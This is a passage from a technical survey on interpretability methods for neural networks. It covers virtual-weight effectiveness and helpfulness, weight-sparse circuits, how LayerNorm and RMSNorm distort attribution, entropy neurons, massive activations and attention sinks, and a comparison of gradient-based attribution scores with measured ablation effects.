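Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. Let $a$ be the list of amounts that the weight adds to each logit, and $p$ the list of output probabilities. Then

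$$\text{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

The variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The score approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in nats, the same unit as the loss. The score is closely related to the curvature score in Optimal Brain Damage.

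For a weight $w$ that runs from a source with activation $s$ to a single logit $j$, the formula becomes

$$\text{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is tiny when the token is very unlikely. If the source activation is 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 200 times as much.

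*Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when the weight is deleted, so it is a form of usefulness in the sense defined at the start. The experimenter has to remove the virtual weight's contribution during the run, because no single number in the model's file corresponds to it. For a weight to logit $j$, with $t$ as the correct next token, helpfulness has an exact formula:

$$\text{helpfulness}(w)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big)+sw\,\mathbf 1(j=t)\Big]$$

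If $sw$ is positive, the first term is always negative because the weight takes a little probability away from every other token. The second term is the benefit when $j$ is the correct answer. For $sw=3$ and $p_j=0.0001$, the weight loses 0.000095 nats at every use and gains 3 nats when $j$ is correct, so it helps overall if $j$ is correct more than about once in 32,000 uses. Finding out whether a weight is helpful can therefore take a great deal of text. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for their random samples.

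### The connection from "IN" to "utions"

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model splits so that "IN" is the second-to-last token and "E" the last. The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The second term of the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero, and the weight can only make the loss worse. It does little damage because other paths push "utions" down so far that its probability stays very low. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top-ranked weights also lead to plausible upper-case continuations.

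Large weights sometimes matter. One feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest virtual weights raise the logits of the East Asian full stop and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights lower the logits of tokens such as "European". These large weights are helpful, and re-ranking them by effectiveness changes little.

A third feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest virtual weights are for Arabic-script tokens. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves these down the list, though some of the weights that remain near the top are harmful.

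The weights into a feature can mislead too. One feature is active on line breaks in blocks of computer code, yet the direct weight from the line-break token is small, and the feature's largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. Position affects the feature both directly and through attention, and these two inputs nearly cancel (when one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99). Their sum is roughly constant, so position has little effect on when the feature becomes active.

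The most effective direct weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies similar amounts of evidence that the text is code for line breaks and for other whitespace, and the negative weights keep the feature off for the other whitespace. A list of the largest positive weights would miss this mechanism.

### How much of the table can go

Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights across the whole range of sizes. Effectiveness was more informative than size. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

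To test effectiveness on many weights at once, they deleted virtual weights from the least effective up and measured the loss on new text.

| Share of virtual weights deleted | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The intact model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of a model that gives every token the same probability. Deleting the 85% of connections ranked least effective lost only 1.4% of that advantage. Deleting the connections with the smallest weights instead did much more damage at every level of deletion. But deleting 99% of connections, which leaves about as many virtual weights as the model has parameters, badly damaged the model even when the least effective ones were deleted first.

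Too many connections are helpful to fit in a readable wiring diagram. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights from a one-layer model, 47.6% were helpful on average. Tens of percent were helpful by a statistically significant margin, which amounts to tens of millions of connections across the model. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, measured one weight at a time, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the model has parameters.

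In the sample, the total benefit from helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from harmful ones. Interference therefore does this model relatively little harm and is mainly a problem for people trying to interpret it. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would shorten the list much, and suggest looking for a better set of features instead.

A connection that does nothing on ordinary text may still matter on unusual text. In the pentagon, the weight from feature 1 to output 3 is harmless until an input activates features 1 and 3 together. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. They think it likely that alignment research can mostly ignore interference weights, but say the idea needs serious scrutiny.

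### From one layer to large models

The "utions" weight shows that a trained transformer can have large connections that only do harm. Tokens and logits come straight from the model's vocabulary, so the example doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features. Anyone who treats the largest virtual weights in another model as its mechanism therefore needs evidence that the model uses them.

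The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Turner and colleagues trained the model on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when they stopped. Longer training could change the amount of interference, although it didn't eliminate interference in Olah and colleagues' toy networks. Larger models also normalise the residual stream, which divides every contribution by a number that depends on the input, so a table of fixed virtual weights no longer reproduces the model exactly. With more layers, a feature can also affect the output through many later features, so its direct connections account for less of its effect.

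Measuring how much connections help also takes a lot of compute, because it means testing each pair of features over a large amount of text, and a model with ten million features has about $10^{14}$ pairs. Turner and colleagues say that neither of their scores scales well to the largest models, except for connections that lead directly to logits. For other connections, measures that need less compute, such as ERA and TWERA, remain useful even though they miss inhibition.

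### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model that has few connections to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many units.

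They then looked for *circuits*, small sets of parts and connections that can do a task alone. For each of 20 simple tasks, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that still performed well when every other part was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than equally accurate circuits in an ordinary "dense" model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a quotation, for example, has 12 parts and nine connections. Two units in the first MLP determine whether a token is a quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

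Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the circuit treat a flat list as nested, and a very long list should dilute the average and make the circuit treat a nested list as flat. Both mistakes occurred, and the second also occurred in the complete model and in dense models of similar ability. Predicting errors on new inputs is stronger evidence than good performance on the inputs used to find the circuit. However, sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

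Drori trained similar models on simple stories and found that a circuit can be small and readable without being faithful to what the complete model does. Turner and colleagues cite this result as a warning against judging circuits only by their size and performance. In one test, Drori replaced the correct pronouns with nonsense, making the right answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 parts compared with about ten for the real task. The search can evidently build a circuit for a task the model never learned.

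Another task used sentences with two names, in which the correct pronoun matched the gender of the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. On those sentences, a circuit can get the right answer by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the complete model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it almost none. These circuits were using the second name's gender, and the complete model must have been using a different method.

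These results are stronger evidence against the search for circuits than against sparse training. Drori set deleted parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori thinks averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues say their test with averages isn't a perfect measure of faithfulness.

Researchers can also apply sparse training to the transcoder instead of the model. *Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders* describes a version in which each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. This method targets interference directly and works with an existing dense model, but its first results were only moderately encouraging.

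Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They deleted a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule was good, this should bring back most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else should bring back little. The rule also had to work on text that the language model hadn't seen.

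In the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse model. The share was 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. Of the weights in the sparse models whose deletion changed the loss most, about a quarter passed. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights much easier to explain, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed the test.

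## Activation strength and normalisation

Turner and colleagues measured interference in a one-layer model without normalisation. Nearly all large language models use normalisation, which makes the effect of an activation depend on the size of everything else in the vector. As a result, an activation can be very large and carry almost no information about the input. A unit can also change a prediction through a route that a common scoring method leaves out.

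### Dividing by the length of the vector

In most current transformers, every attention block and every MLP works on a normalised copy of the residual stream, and the model normalises the stream once more before the unembedding. GPT-2 uses *LayerNorm*:

$$\text{LN}(x)=\frac{x-m(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x)+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $m(x)$ and $\text{Var}(x)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's own coordinates, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. Llama and Qwen models use *RMSNorm*, which doesn't subtract the mean:

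$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma$$

Without $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$, the formula becomes $\sqrt d\,x/\lVert x\rVert$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, so every vector comes out with the same length. Researchers can merge the mean subtraction, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the neighbouring weight matrices, but not the division, because the divisor changes with the input.

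Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the output layer reads only the first. We omit the factor $\sqrt d$ from the normalisation. The vector (3, 0) has length 3 and normalises to (1, 0). If an MLP then adds 4 to the second coordinate, the vector becomes (3, 4), which has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). The MLP changed only the second coordinate, but this reduced the value the output layer reads from 1 to 0.6.

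After normalisation, a fixed contribution is smaller when the rest of the vector is larger. In the example, a first coordinate of 3 becomes 1 when the second coordinate is 0, 0.6 when it is 4 and 0.07 when it is 40.

If the output layer multiplies the first coordinate by 5 to get the logit for "yes", and the logit for "no" is always zero, the added 4 lowers the logit for "yes" from 5 to 3. The model still answers "yes", but the probability of "yes" falls from 99.3% to 95.3%.

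### Scoring parts by what the output layer reads

Researchers often score a part by multiplying its output by the unembedding, a method called *direct logit attribution*. It uses the divisor from the actual run, as if removing the part would leave the divisor unchanged. Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $c$ the part's output and $s(\cdot)$ the divisor, with the linear steps merged into $W_U$. The attribution and the exact direct effect are then

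$$\text{DLA}(c)=W_U\,\frac{c}{s(r)},\qquad \text{DE}(c)=W_U\left[\frac{r}{s(r)}-\frac{r-c}{s(r-c)}\right]$$

In the example, direct logit attribution gives the added 4 a score of zero, because the output layer doesn't read the second coordinate. But the added 4 has a direct effect on the logit of 3 − 5 = −2.

The method also misjudges parts that the output layer can read. Suppose the 3 in the first coordinate is the sum of 1 from one attention head and 2 from another. The head that adds 1 gets a score of 5 × 1/5 = 1. Without it, the vector would be (2, 4), with length 4.47, and the logit would be 2.24 instead of 3. The head's direct effect is 0.76, less than its score, because removing it also shortens the vector, which increases the effect of everything that remains.

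Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 text sequences. The average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Because this is a ratio of two averages, we can't tell from it how many heads the method would rank in the wrong order.

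The exact direct effect takes little more work to compute, because it needs only the stored values of $r$ and $c$ and a second pass through the final normalisation and the unembedding.

### Entropy neurons

Training with an L2 penalty discourages large weights, which suggests that a unit with large weights is doing something useful. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore looked at the units with the largest weight norms in a version of GPT-2 Medium. Most were uninteresting and mainly active on the token that begins a text. But for the unit with the 15th largest norm, in the last layer, multiplying the output weights by the unembedding gave nearly the same small number for every token, with a lower variance than for any other unit in the model. Adding the same number to every token's logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the unit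 seemed to do almost nothing.

A unit in the last layer can only affect the final prediction, and the remaining way it could do so is through the normalisation. Gurnee and colleagues fixed the unit's activation at increasingly large values and compared it with 20 random units from the last two layers. As the activation increased, the divisor in the final LayerNorm rose sharply. The correct token's rank hardly changed, but the probabilities became more evenly spread. *Entropy* measures this spread, so they called the unit an *entropy neuron*. They also found a unit whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction. It lowered the divisor and made the model more confident.

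Fixing an activation by hand shows what a unit can do, but not what it does on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases in which raising the activation lowered the entropy. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, therefore used mean ablation. If $n_i$ is the activation of a last-layer unit, $\bar n_i$ is its average and $w_i$ is the unit's vector of output weights, this changes the final residual stream from $x$ to

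$$x^{-i}=x+(\bar n_i-n_i)\,w_i$$

They then calculated the change in loss in two ways. For the total effect, they let LayerNorm compute a new divisor from $x^{-i}$. For the direct effect, they held the divisor at its value in the intact run:

$$\text{total}_i=\mathbb E\left|L\!\left(W_U\tfrac{x}{s(x)}\right)-L\!\left(W_U\tfrac{x^{-i}}{s(x^{-i})}\right)\right|,\qquad \text{direct}_i=\mathbb E\left|L\!\left(W_U\tfrac{x}{s(x)}\right)-L\!\left(W_U\tfrac{x^{-i}}{s(x)}\right)\right|$$

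$W_U$ again includes the linear steps. "Direct effect" has a narrower meaning here than in Baroni and colleagues' measurement, which includes the change in the divisor.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly for 100 random units in GPT-2 Small. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, which in some cases was only a small fraction of the total.

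These units can have large weights without moving the logits because of the unembedding matrix, which turns the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 Small's residual stream into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to rank directions in the stream by how strongly the matrix passes them on. For about the last dozen directions, the strength drops almost to zero. These directions form a near-null space, like the second coordinate in the example, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively to it. Entropy neurons also appear in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

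Stolfo and colleagues found that these units make the model less confident when it continues a repeated passage. This raises the loss when its prediction is right but reduces the loss when it is confidently wrong.

Weight size was a better clue here than direct logit attribution, which would have made the units look unimportant. It was still a weak clue because most of the other units with large norms were uninteresting. A part that writes to the near-null space isn't necessarily important either. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied sparse autoencoder features that point into this space. Ablating some of them changed the entropy much more than ablating random features did, but ablating others hardly changed it.

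Entropy neurons don't explain every change in a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained further, for example to follow instructions. The entropy neurons were largely the same in both, with similar weights, so they couldn't account for the difference in confidence.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues tested the role of the divisor in each LayerNorm by replacing it with a constant, its average over many tokens. Replacing all the divisors at once ruined the model, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On test text similar to the training text, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than that of the best comparison model.

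Direct logit attribution was exact without the changing divisor, as the algebra requires. In a control model with the same amount of extra training but with LayerNorm kept, the error was 58%, so the extra training alone didn't reduce it.

In GPT-2 Medium, the same three entropy neurons stood out by their weights in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. Mean-ablating each of them raised the loss in the original but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. Their weights still looked important, but removing LayerNorm had removed the route by which they affected the output. The ablations also had less effect in the control than in the original, so the extra training had weakened these neurons even with LayerNorm in place.

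The models without LayerNorm were overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons is only part of the reason, because the other parts of the network also had to handle inputs of varying size.

They had expected attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching, to become more accurate too. It did not on 480 prompts in GPT-2 Small, so other nonlinear parts of the network probably cause most of its error. The edited models also only approximate the originals, because the extra training changed them in other ways.

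### Activations thousands of times larger than the rest

Super weights act partly through massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as *massive* if its absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. A layer had at most four massive activations among some 40,000. They were always in the same two coordinates of the residual stream, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

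The coordinates that make magnitude pruning so harmful in LLaMA models are large on many tokens, while massive activations appear on very few. Sun, Chen and colleagues found no overlap between the two in LLaMA2-7B or LLaMA2-13B.

Massive activations rank first by strength, but they hardly depend on the text. Over 100 passages, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, about 6% of the average. An ordinary activation averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

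When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values left accuracy at 68.94%, and zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. The model therefore depends on these activations being present but not on how they vary between texts, so they work like biases.

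*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury et al., 2025) repeated the two ablations in many more models. The table shows some of its perplexity results on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
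| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

The activations in every row meet the same definition of "massive", but the effect of zeroing them ranges from harmless to catastrophic. Even within one family of models, zeroing raised perplexity from 6.88 to 172 in Gemma-3-4B but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which massive activations a model needs. The damage tended to be worse when the activations appeared suddenly in early layers, stayed constant and disappeared suddenly near the end, but there were exceptions.

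### How normalisation turns them into a constant

Normalisation explains why making a massive activation even larger changes so little. If two of a stream's 4,096 coordinates are 2,600 and −1,500 and the rest are small, the vector's length is about 3,002, and RMSNorm multiplies the vector by 64/3,002. The two large coordinates become 55 and −32, and they would still do so if both were doubled. A coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.004, whereas on an ordinary token with a root-mean-square activation of 0.5 it would become 0.4, nearly 100 times as much. The next block therefore receives almost nothing except the two large coordinates.

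*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that the large coordinates also keep nearly the same ratio to each other on every token that has them. After normalisation, these tokens all have almost the same vector, whatever words they stand for. In Llama 2 7B, one early MLP adds the large values, and an MLP near the end cancels them by adding nearly equal values with the opposite sign.

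The activation that triggers a massive activation can be fairly small. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined the input to the MLP that produces the massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, a single coordinate of the normalised input had a value of 8.8 on the first token, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. They then fed the MLP random vectors. It produced massive activations when the largest value was in this coordinate, but not when it was in the other coordinates they tried. With the most extreme random inputs, the output reached about 400. Ranking activations by size across the whole model would therefore place the output far above the input coordinate that controls it.

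### Attention sinks and compression

Massive activations usually occur on tokens that are *attention sinks*, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights at each position must add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to move, and the weight can then go to a token that contributes very little. In the median head of the GPT-2 Medium version that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the vector from the first token was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A large attention weight on the first token can therefore mean that the head has almost no effect.

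A token with massive activations has a nearly constant vector, so its key is nearly the same on every text and a head can easily learn queries that match it. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested the connection between massive activations and attention sinks in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The massive activation no longer formed, and the share of heads that used the first token as a sink fell from 85–100% to zero.

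The same ablation also removed an effect called compression, in which the matrix of residual-stream vectors for all tokens in a text normally has very low entropy in the middle layers. Low entropy here means that nearly all of the matrix's squared length lies along a few directions. After the ablation, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that massive activations force this to happen. If $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ is the total squared length of all the others, the strongest direction accounts for at least

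$$\frac{M}{M+R}$$

of the total. If the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, that share is at least 99.9%. The bound holds whatever the other vectors contain. Low entropy therefore doesn't show that the model has discarded information about the other tokens, although Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do argue that the middle layers compress what they represent.

The order in which massive activations and attention sinks appear supports the idea that the activations help cause the sinks, but not equally in every model. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before sinks in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. The sinks in Llama depend on a few coordinates that an experimenter can intercept, while those in GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm,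 arise elsewhere. The interventions used only eight text sequences and the three largest coordinates.

### Artefact or function

Researchers still disagree about whether models need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that these activations are largely a side effect of where current transformers place normalisation. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. The table gives the perplexity, the share of attention sinks and the size of the largest activation for four versions.

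| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The largest activation shrank by a factor of 7 to 41, while the sinks remained and perplexity improved slightly. Larger spikes didn't produce more sinks. In another run with the standard design and without an L2 penalty, the largest activation grew to 12,275, while the share of sinks fell to 33.8% and perplexity was slightly worse.

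The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm support the same conclusion. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the length of the first token's vector reached about 3,600 with LayerNorm and stayed between 300 and 500 without it. Without LayerNorm, the share of sink heads fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. Sinks can evidently form without massive activations, even though removing them from a trained LLaMA3 8B destroys its sinks.

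In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) argues against one version of the artefact view, which holds that models develop massive activations because the residual stream has to serve as both a scratchpad and the place for the final answer. Vemula trained small models with a separate, protected stream for the answer, which should have stayed free of outliers if this explanation were right. In the model with 290 million parameters, the protected stream still developed an outlier. It was smaller than in a standard model (7 times the median coordinate instead of 28), but much more concentrated on the first token. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream made the outlier even more concentrated.

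Vemula concludes that the models probably rely on this feature. But in the same study, a model with normalised queries and keys had an outlier about as small as in the protected stream and weaker on the first token than elsewhere, and perplexity was about the same. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training tends to produce such outliers than that models need them. Vemula trained each version only once, and these outliers are far smaller than those in large models.

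In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) set part of the first token's input to attention to zero in Qwen3-4B, from the layer where the massive activation appears onward. They removed the coordinates with the largest RMSNorm weights first. The intact model averaged 64.4% on five sets of questions, compared with 64.9% after removing 10% of the coordinates, 64.6% after removing 70%, and 37.9% after removing all of them. But a model fine-tuned with all of them removed reached 62.2%.

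Shi and colleagues conclude that sinks are useful but too rigid. The gains from partial removal are weak evidence of rigidity because they are under half a percentage point. The recovery after fine-tuning is more informative because it shows that a model can learn to do largely without something it depends on heavily at first.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a trained model depends on massive activations with whether a good model has to have them. Zeroing the activations shows that some trained models clearly depend on them, but the 7-billion-parameter models trained with a different design suggest that a good model can do without them. The evidence that attention sinks are necessary is stronger, since they remained after every change to the normalisation.

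Not all large activations behave this way. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ranking tokens by activation size is useful for following massive activations through the layers of standard transformers. In models that mix standard attention with simpler linear attention, sink tokens rank lower and less consistently, so the study also used attention weights. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) describes massive activations as the main carriers of meaning in diffusion transformers, a type of image generator. Researchers therefore have to check whether very large activations carry content in each type of model.

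### Units that respond strongly to one class

Activation strength can also mean how much more a unit responds to one kind of input than to others. A common measure for image classifiers is the *class selectivity index*. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes, the index is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

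A unit that averages 9 on pictures of beds and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Rescaling the unit's activations doesn't change this score, because the scaling factor cancels, so selectivity avoids one of the main problems with raw activations. A unit that responds only to beds looks like an important part of a bed detector.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues compared this index with the effect of ablating units in image classifiers. Selectivity poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. More selective units tended to matter less in early layers, and selectivity was unrelated to importance in later layers. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review that discusses the result, adds that ablating a single unit usually had little effect on accuracy.

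A reply by Zhou and colleagues, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), confirmed that ablating one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but found that it often seriously reduces accuracy on a few classes. For example, removing a unit selective for beds made the network much worse at recognising scenes such as bedrooms. Overall accuracy can hide such damage. With 100 equally common classes, a fall of 30 percentage points in one class lowers the average by only 0.3 points. To test whether a model relies on a unit for one behaviour, auditors should therefore measure that behaviour separately.

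A single ablation can also understate what selective units do because units can be redundant. If several units respond to beds, the others can make up for the loss of one. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) mentions an earlier study that agreed with Morcos and colleagues when it removed one unit at a time, but found selectivity beneficial when it removed many cumulatively.

Ablating a trained network also can't show whether the network had to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the loss that discouraged selectivity during training. They found that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can make them perform worse, results they summarise in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020).

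## Attribution scores compared with measured effects

Selectivity, like weight size and activation strength, doesn't measure how the output responds to a part of the network. Attribution scores include this response, usually through a gradient, so they should come closer to the effects measured by ablation and patching, and on many tasks they do. But the common scores correspond to different questions in the opening section, and they can give different results even in a network with two inputs.

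### Five scores on one small network

The *gradient*, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the sensitivity of the output to input $i$. *Gradient times input* multiplies it by the input's distance from a baseline $\bar x$, which is often zero:

$$(x_i-\bar x_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear function this is the input's exact contribution. *Integrated gradients* deals with nonlinear functions by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

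$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(\bar x)$. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points on the line.

The *Shapley value*, introduced earlier, averages an input's effect over all orders. If there are $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have baseline values, then

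$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

These scores also add up to the difference in output. SHAP is the usual name for methods that calculate or approximate them.

*Attribution patching* estimates the result of activation patching. If a part has activation $a_i$ on the prompt under study and $\tilde a_i$ on a different prompt, the estimated change in output is

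$$(\tilde a_i-a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

This is gradient times input with the other prompt as the baseline and the sign reversed.

The table shows these scores for the first network in the opening section, $y=2h_1-h_2$, on the input (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). A forward pass is an ordinary run of the network. A backward pass calculates the gradients for all inputs and internal parts at once.

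| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Passes needed for $n$ inputs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 1 forward, 1 backward | Sensitivity |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 3 | 1 forward, 1 backward | Contribution, if the function is linear |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | $m$ forward, $m$ backward | Contribution |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 2.5 | $2^n$ forward, if exact | Contribution |
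| Attribution patching, estimated drop | 3 | 3 | 2 forward, 1 backward | Estimate of necessity |
| Measured drop when set to zero | 4 | 3 | $n+1$ forward | Necessity |

Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 4 rather than 3 because $h_2$ switches off once $x_1$ falls below 1, and the slope then rises from 1 to 2. The gradient at (3, 1) does not reflect that switch. Integrated gradients does not capture it either, because it shrinks both inputs together and $h_2$ stays on throughout. The Shapley value of 3.5 is the average of 3, the effect of adding $x_1$ first, and 4, the effect of adding it last. Adding an input last is the reverse of ablating it, so Shapley values average the ablation effect with the effects of adding the input earlier.

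None of these scores measures usefulness unless $f$ is the loss on correct answers, averaged over data.

In a large model, activation patching takes far more computation than attribution patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of Chinchilla 70B, which has about 2.7 billion combinations of an MLP unit and a token position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Activation patching needs a forward pass for each combination, while attribution patching needs three passes in all.

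### Saturation

Because gradients are local, they can be badly wrong where the function has levelled off. Take

$$f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$$

This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input and attribution patching also give 0. But setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 1. Integrated gradients from 0 gets this right, because the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second:

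$$2\times\big(\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0\big)=1$$

With only a few points on the line, the answer is approximate. Five equally spaced points, ending at $x=2$, give 0.8.

Attention heads saturate in the same way. When only one key changes, the attention weight on its position is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is that position's score relative to the others. At $z=8$ the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.0003. If patching the key lowers $z$ to 0, the weight falls by 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.003. Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys in the language model Pythia-12B whose effects attribution patching had missed, apparently for this reason. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

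### Checks with random weights

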